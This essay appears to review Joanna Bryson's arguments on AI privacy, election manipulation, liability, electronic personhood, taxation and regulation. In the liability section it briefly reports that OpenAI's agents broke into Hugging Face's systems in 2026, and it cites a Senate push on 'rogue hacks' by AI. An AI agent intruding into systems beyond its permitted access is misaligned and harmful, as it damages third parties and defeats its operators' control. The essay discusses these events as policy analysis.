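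### Personal records, prediction and persecution

Bryson sees ICT's effect on privacy as more distinctive. Governments spied on their citizens long before computers, but most people could assume that nobody would bother to look for them among millions of others. Now almost everyone leaves lasting records through bills, phones, credit histories and social media, and software can search those records for patterns. Bryson says we are all celebrities to some extent, because a stranger can identify anyone from their face or shopping habits.

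Bryson explains that the better a model predicts people in general, the less data it needs about any one person. Suppose a company learns from millions of customers that people with two habits nearly always vote the same way. It can then guess a new customer's vote from those two habits alone. A person who shares very little may therefore still be predictable, because other people supplied the model's training data.

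How much data someone has reason to collect depends on their purpose. A scientist studying a population can often use a small random sample, but Bryson argues that somebody who wants to find and influence particular individuals has a reason to collect everything. She adds in a footnote that the scientist's sample must be truly random. Commercial and government data often leave some people out, and researchers may then need far more data to reach the same accuracy, so a large collection isn't always a sign of bad intentions.

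People have reason to fear such predictions, which others may use to manipulate their behavior or punish them for their beliefs. This fear also harms society, because people who hide their opinions contribute fewer ideas.

Bryson's main example of persecution is China's treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang. Citing Human Rights Watch and a *Washington Post* editorial, she writes that the government put more than a million citizens in re-education camps, some for only casual expressions of Muslim identity, using a surveillance system meant to protect them. She also reports allegations that the camps use cameras to assess prisoners' moods, so that guards can punish anyone who doesn't look happy to comply. Such a system would be dangerous even if it were inaccurate, since guards could punish prisoners whose expressions the software had misread.

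Governments have persecuted potential opponents without AI. Bryson mentions Stalin's Soviet Union and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, where rulers removed or killed educated people who might have led an opposition. AI makes targets easier to find, including people who have particular attitudes but have never joined an organisation. Bryson also warns that a government that believes exaggerated promises about automation may decide it no longer needs some of its people for labour or new ideas, and so place less value on their lives.

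### Close elections and the targeting of voters

The other danger, manipulation, connects privacy with inequality. Bryson says that periods of high inequality and polarization tend to have very close elections, even when the candidates don't seem evenly matched. Close elections are easier to manipulate because fewer votes decide them, and she thinks weak countries may use this to disrupt stronger ones. Strategists could use personal data to find persuadable voters, or people they might encourage to vote or stay home.

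Of the two votes she has in mind, the US presidential election of 2016 was much closer than Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total, so about 39,000 people changing sides in the right places would have reversed the result. The margin in the referendum was about 1.27 million votes, so roughly 635,000 people would have had to change sides. Polarization also has an opposite effect that she doesn't discuss. If most voters feel strongly about their side, fewer are open to persuasion, so each vote may be harder to change.

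At the start of the essay, Bryson writes of "increasing evidence" that AI targeting of swing voters altered both results, but later she says only that people have alleged it. Her sources are newspaper articles and a July 2018 update from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The office was investigating Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign and had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. In the update, the office raised serious concerns about how campaigns and companies handled personal data and announced that it intended to fine Facebook £500,000. It was investigating whether they had broken data protection law, not whether they had changed anyone's vote.

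In her final findings to Parliament in October 2020, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. She also found that the company had mostly used widely available methods, and that some of its own staff doubted how well its predictions worked. Her findings remove much of the support for the best-known version of the Brexit claim. They don't show that targeting had no effect, because other firms targeted voters with online advertisements, but nobody has shown that targeting changed either result.

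Bryson also asks whether citizens could claim compensation for such manipulation, and she uses Brexit to show how large the damage might be. Her essay on BBVA OpenMind gives the cost as £23 billion in lost tax revenue over two years, "or £44 million a week", but £23 billion over two years is about £221 million a week. Over one year it would be about £442 million a week, so she may have misread an annual figure and dropped a zero. The cost of Brexit would be damage from targeting only if targeting had changed the referendum result.

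### Persuasion by conversation

In 2025 two large sets of experiments tested persuasion through conversations between voters and chatbots, which hardly existed when Bryson wrote. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Giving a model personal information about the participant changed its effect on opinions by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

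In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether talking with a chatbot changed voters' support for real candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and a campaign would find it much harder to get opposing voters to talk with its chatbot.

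Together the experiments suggest that a chatbot doesn't need much personal data to persuade people, so privacy laws alone may offer little protection. But the experiments tested whether personal data help tailor an argument, whereas Bryson was at least as concerned with using data to choose whom to contact. A campaign could use personal records to find undecided voters in a few close states and then have a chatbot talk to them, but neither team tested this.

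## Bryson's proposals on tax, liability and regulation

Bryson proposes new taxes and more support for workers, but she thinks courts can deal with most of the harm AI causes under existing rules. People design and run every AI system, so in her view the law should treat it like any other manufactured product.

### Liability for harm

Bryson writes that owners are at fault if they misuse an AI system. If the system causes harm in proper use, she says the manufacturer is likely to be liable unless it can prove that it took all reasonable care (due diligence) and that the circumstances were exceptional.

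In *AI & Global Governance*, a 2018 post for the United Nations University, Bryson lists the evidence a careful company should have. The company should record who wrote each piece of code, when and why, and which data and software libraries it used. It should also test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. Bryson's model is the driverless car. She writes that after every fatal crash, the public knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did, and the companies had to answer for it.

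The crash she links to doesn't fit this description well. It shows that good records can explain an accident and still leave people arguing about who is responsible. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and about two months later federal investigators published what its sensors had detected. The records showed that the software had taken the woman first for an unknown object, then for a vehicle and then for a bicycle. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family. They charged the driver who was supposed to be watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

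Bryson rejects the objection that AI is too complex for anyone to answer for. She argues that a company is responsible for its accounts, not for the synapses in its accountants' brains. Similarly, it needn't explain every learned number in a neural network, as long as it can tell whether the system is behaving as intended. A bank also answers for its accountants' errors if its own checks should have caught them. This is a good reply to manufacturers that use complexity as an excuse, but it works best where somebody can check the result, as an auditor checks accounts. An AI agent with an open-ended task, such as finding new customers, may do harm that nobody thought to check for, and a court would then have to decide which checks the company should have had.

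The due diligence defence is the weakest part of her rule. If a manufacturer takes every reasonable precaution and its product still injures someone, the victim bears the cost. Because the manufacturer pays nothing for such accidents, however many robots it sells, liability gives it no reason to sell fewer. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the manufacturer pays and can spread the cost through prices or insurance. But strict liability may keep some useful products off the market, especially those from small firms that can't afford the insurance.

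The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability. In its preamble, the European Union calls liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but proving that it was careful isn't enough.

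In another respect, the directive is harder on victims than Bryson's rule, because victims normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts must, however, presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

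The directive expressly counts software as a product. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), this includes AI systems and software that people use online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Companies can't exclude their liability by contract.

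These rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, all 27 member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December. Less than four months before the deadline, Baird (2026) counted three states that had finished and twelve more with draft laws.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer. Companies can't claim under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product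 on the market or into service, which may protect a company that is still testing a model.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault under national law, including in cases of discrimination, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new law, and that one of them wants it to cover testing and development. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. But that act mainly sets rules for preventing harm and does little to compensate victims. In the United States, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold makers and users of advanced AI civilly and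 criminally liable. The lawmakers who want these changes agree with Bryson that people should be held responsible for AI, but they doubt that existing law is enough to ensure it.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would themselves be responsible for any damage they caused. Bryson calls this "a terrible idea". She argued against it in a 2017 paper with two law professors, Tom Grant and Mihailis Diamantis. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018), she suggests that this paper may prove more important than her *Science* study of bias.

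Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person. Legal personality is a set of rights and duties that the law can give to almost anything, including companies and, in New Zealand, a river. They object that people would use robots with this status to avoid paying for harm. They compare such robots to the International Tin Council, a body through which governments tried to control the tin market. When the price collapsed, the council couldn't pay its debts. Its creditors couldn't recover the money from the member governments, because only the council legally owed it.

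As an invented example, suppose a delivery firm transfers its robots to an electronic person that holds €100,000 and has no insurance. One robot then causes €5 million of harm. If only the electronic person is liable, the victims can recover at most €100,000, and the firm keeps whatever it earned from the robots before the accident.

A firm can already try something similar by putting its robots into a subsidiary with €100,000. Bryson accepts that shell companies are already a problem, but she expects electronic persons to make it far worse. Courts can make a company's owners pay but rarely do, and if nobody directs a robot, they might find no one to hold liable. Lawmakers could instead require every electronic person to carry insurance, and a €5 million policy would pay the victims in full. But they could equally require the delivery firm to buy that policy, without making the robots legal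 persons.

Bryson's essay also discusses electronic personhood as a way to tax robots, based on the popular idea that a robot that takes someone's job should pay tax as that person did. She objects that AI can't be counted the way people can. One program might control a hundred delivery robots, or a hundred programs might control one, and there is no measure like horsepower for how many workers an algorithm replaces. Developers could therefore structure their systems to minimize their taxes. She makes the same objection to Bill Gates's proposal for a robot tax, which doesn't involve legal personality.

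Her last objection is that legal penalties don't deter machines as they deter people. Engineers build machines from separable parts, so she thinks they can't make concern for social standing as fundamental to a machine as evolution made it to social animals. This is a strong argument against punishing robots, but a weaker one against making them pay compensation, since an insurer can pay a victim even if penalties don't deter the robot. The main danger of making robots pay is that the people responsible for them would have less reason to be careful.

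The best case for limited personhood concerns AI without an identifiable owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues argue that societies can split personhood into rights and duties and grant only those that solve a practical problem. For example, an AI agent might have a legal identity that lets others make contracts with it and impose sanctions on it. *Formalizing rights and duties for legal personhood*, an online forum post, answers the worry that AI can't fully understand the law by pointing out that most adults don't either.

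If an anonymous developer releases an agent that earns money and rents its own computers, and then disappears, Bryson's rule leaves the agent's victims with nobody to sue. A court could seize the agent's money if the law recognised the agent as a defendant. This gap is probably small so far. Recognising agents as defendants would be safe only if every person or company that was already liable stayed liable, because otherwise developers would benefit from disappearing.

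Legislators have mostly agreed with Bryson. The European Parliament said in October 2020 that AI systems don't need legal personality, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny it to them.

### Taxing wealth and supporting work

Bryson wants governments to tax wealth, such as a company's market value, because she thinks income is harder to measure when people exchange data for services without a price. Countries would share the revenue according to the value of the data each supplies. In a hypothetical case, a 0.2% annual tax on a company worth €1 trillion would raise €2 billion a year. If people in Germany supplied a tenth of the value of the company's data, Germany would get €200 million.

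There is no agreed way to calculate that tenth. Ten minutes of one person's searches may be worth far more to an advertiser than ten minutes of another's, and Bryson says that some data have no value until somebody finds a use for them years later. Market values also fluctuate widely, and private companies have no daily share price. A company with a high valuation but no profit might struggle to pay the tax in cash. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who proposed a 0.2% tax of this kind in 2022, would let companies pay in newly issued shares, which addresses the shortage of cash but not the other problems.

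Governments have struggled to carry out even a narrower reform. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed an OECD plan to let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profits according to where their customers are. The treaty needed to implement it has never come into force, and the United States withdrew its support in January 2025. A second part of the plan, a 15% minimum tax on multinationals' profits, operates in many countries, but in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American groups from its main cross-border rules. Several European countries have their own taxes on large firms' digital revenue, but neither these nor the OECD measures tax a company's market value.

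Bryson suggests that a large market such as the European Economic Area could demand a share of the wealth in return for access to its citizens. Canada tried a modest version, a tax on digital revenue, but dropped it in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Europe has more bargaining power than Canada, but it would face the same kind of pressure.

Her proposals for workers are more conventional. She supports higher minimum wages, and argues that raising pay only for government employees would help other workers too, because private employers would have to compete for staff. Doruk Cengiz and colleagues (2019) examined 138 increases in American states' minimum wages and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the next five years. This is evidence against critics' fear that such increases destroy jobs, but the increases came before generative AI, and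 higher wages give employers more reason to automate.

Bryson also admires German short-time work, in which a company in difficulty cuts employees' hours and the state replaces part of their lost pay. Workers can retrain, and the company keeps people it will need later. The scheme suits a temporary recession, but if AI removes the work permanently, the state may only be paying to delay job losses. It also does nothing for young people who haven't been hired.

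Bryson opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, for three reasons. Many supporters hope to fund it by cutting public services that people will increasingly need. People would soon take the payment for granted, as they do rubbish collection. Most importantly, she wants money to reach people through local work, because neighbours depend on one another for things such as safety and clean water.

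Her first reason applies only to schemes funded by cuts. The second is doubtful, because Alaskans have received a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth since 1982 and still argue about its size at elections. The third is a preference about how communities should work, and it assumes that enough paid work will exist. Basic payments also needn't replace work. In a three-year American trial by the non-profit OpenResearch, people who received $1,000 a month worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group.

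### Privacy

Bryson considers strong encryption essential and rejects back doors, which are deliberate weaknesses that let the authorities read protected data. She says criminals or other bad actors have exploited every back door. That is hard to prove for all of them, but in 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

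She also favours treating personal data as part of the person, so that a company could use the data only under a contract and couldn't pass it on without consent. She admits people would struggle to prove a violation, and thinks governments should defend them, for example through class actions. But consent can't protect people from predictions a company makes about them using other people's data.

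Bryson praises the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process at the start of July 2026.

### Whether existing law is enough

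Parliaments work slowly, partly by design, so that people and businesses can plan ahead. Bryson therefore wants experts in professional bodies to write standards for AI, while governments monitor the work and enforce the standards. She even says that "we do not need to change legislation at all" if governments hold organisations to account in the established ways.

The Product Liability Directive supports her principle but not this claim. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the EU's 1985 law on defective products covered software, and the EU had to pass a new law to settle the question.

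The EU AI Act tests her faith in standards. It sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that select job applicants, and relies on technical standards to turn them into working procedures. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. In this case the standards took longer than the legislation. Standards bodies arguably had a harder task than writing standards of their own, because they had to turn a complicated law into procedures. But handing the details to experts still didn't make regulation keep pace with AI.

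Other parts of the act do apply. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute tells Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the Commission has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose models and fine them since 2 August 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent was due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

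A code of practice for makers of general-purpose models is closer to what Bryson had in mind. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is effective. They must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This puts named people in charge without requiring anyone to explain each number in the model, much as in Bryson's comparison with accounts.

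Three American states have passed laws for the most powerful AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares their rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

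These laws deal mainly with disclosure, not compensation, but they may give courts and prosecutors some of the records that Bryson's test of due diligence depends on. Companies previously had little legal duty to publish such records. The laws may not last, since *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

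Bryson's claim about legislation is also hard to reconcile with her conclusion that AI may require "radical innovations in the way we govern". She is thinking mainly of taxation there, so one could read her as wanting new tax law but existing liability law. But she also wants governments to require safe or transparent designs, praises the GDPR, which was new legislation, and says that compensation for foreign interference in elections may need new treaties. A more consistent position would be that legislators should set general duties and leave the technical details to standards. The European delay suggests that legislators would also need to specify what applies when the standards are late.
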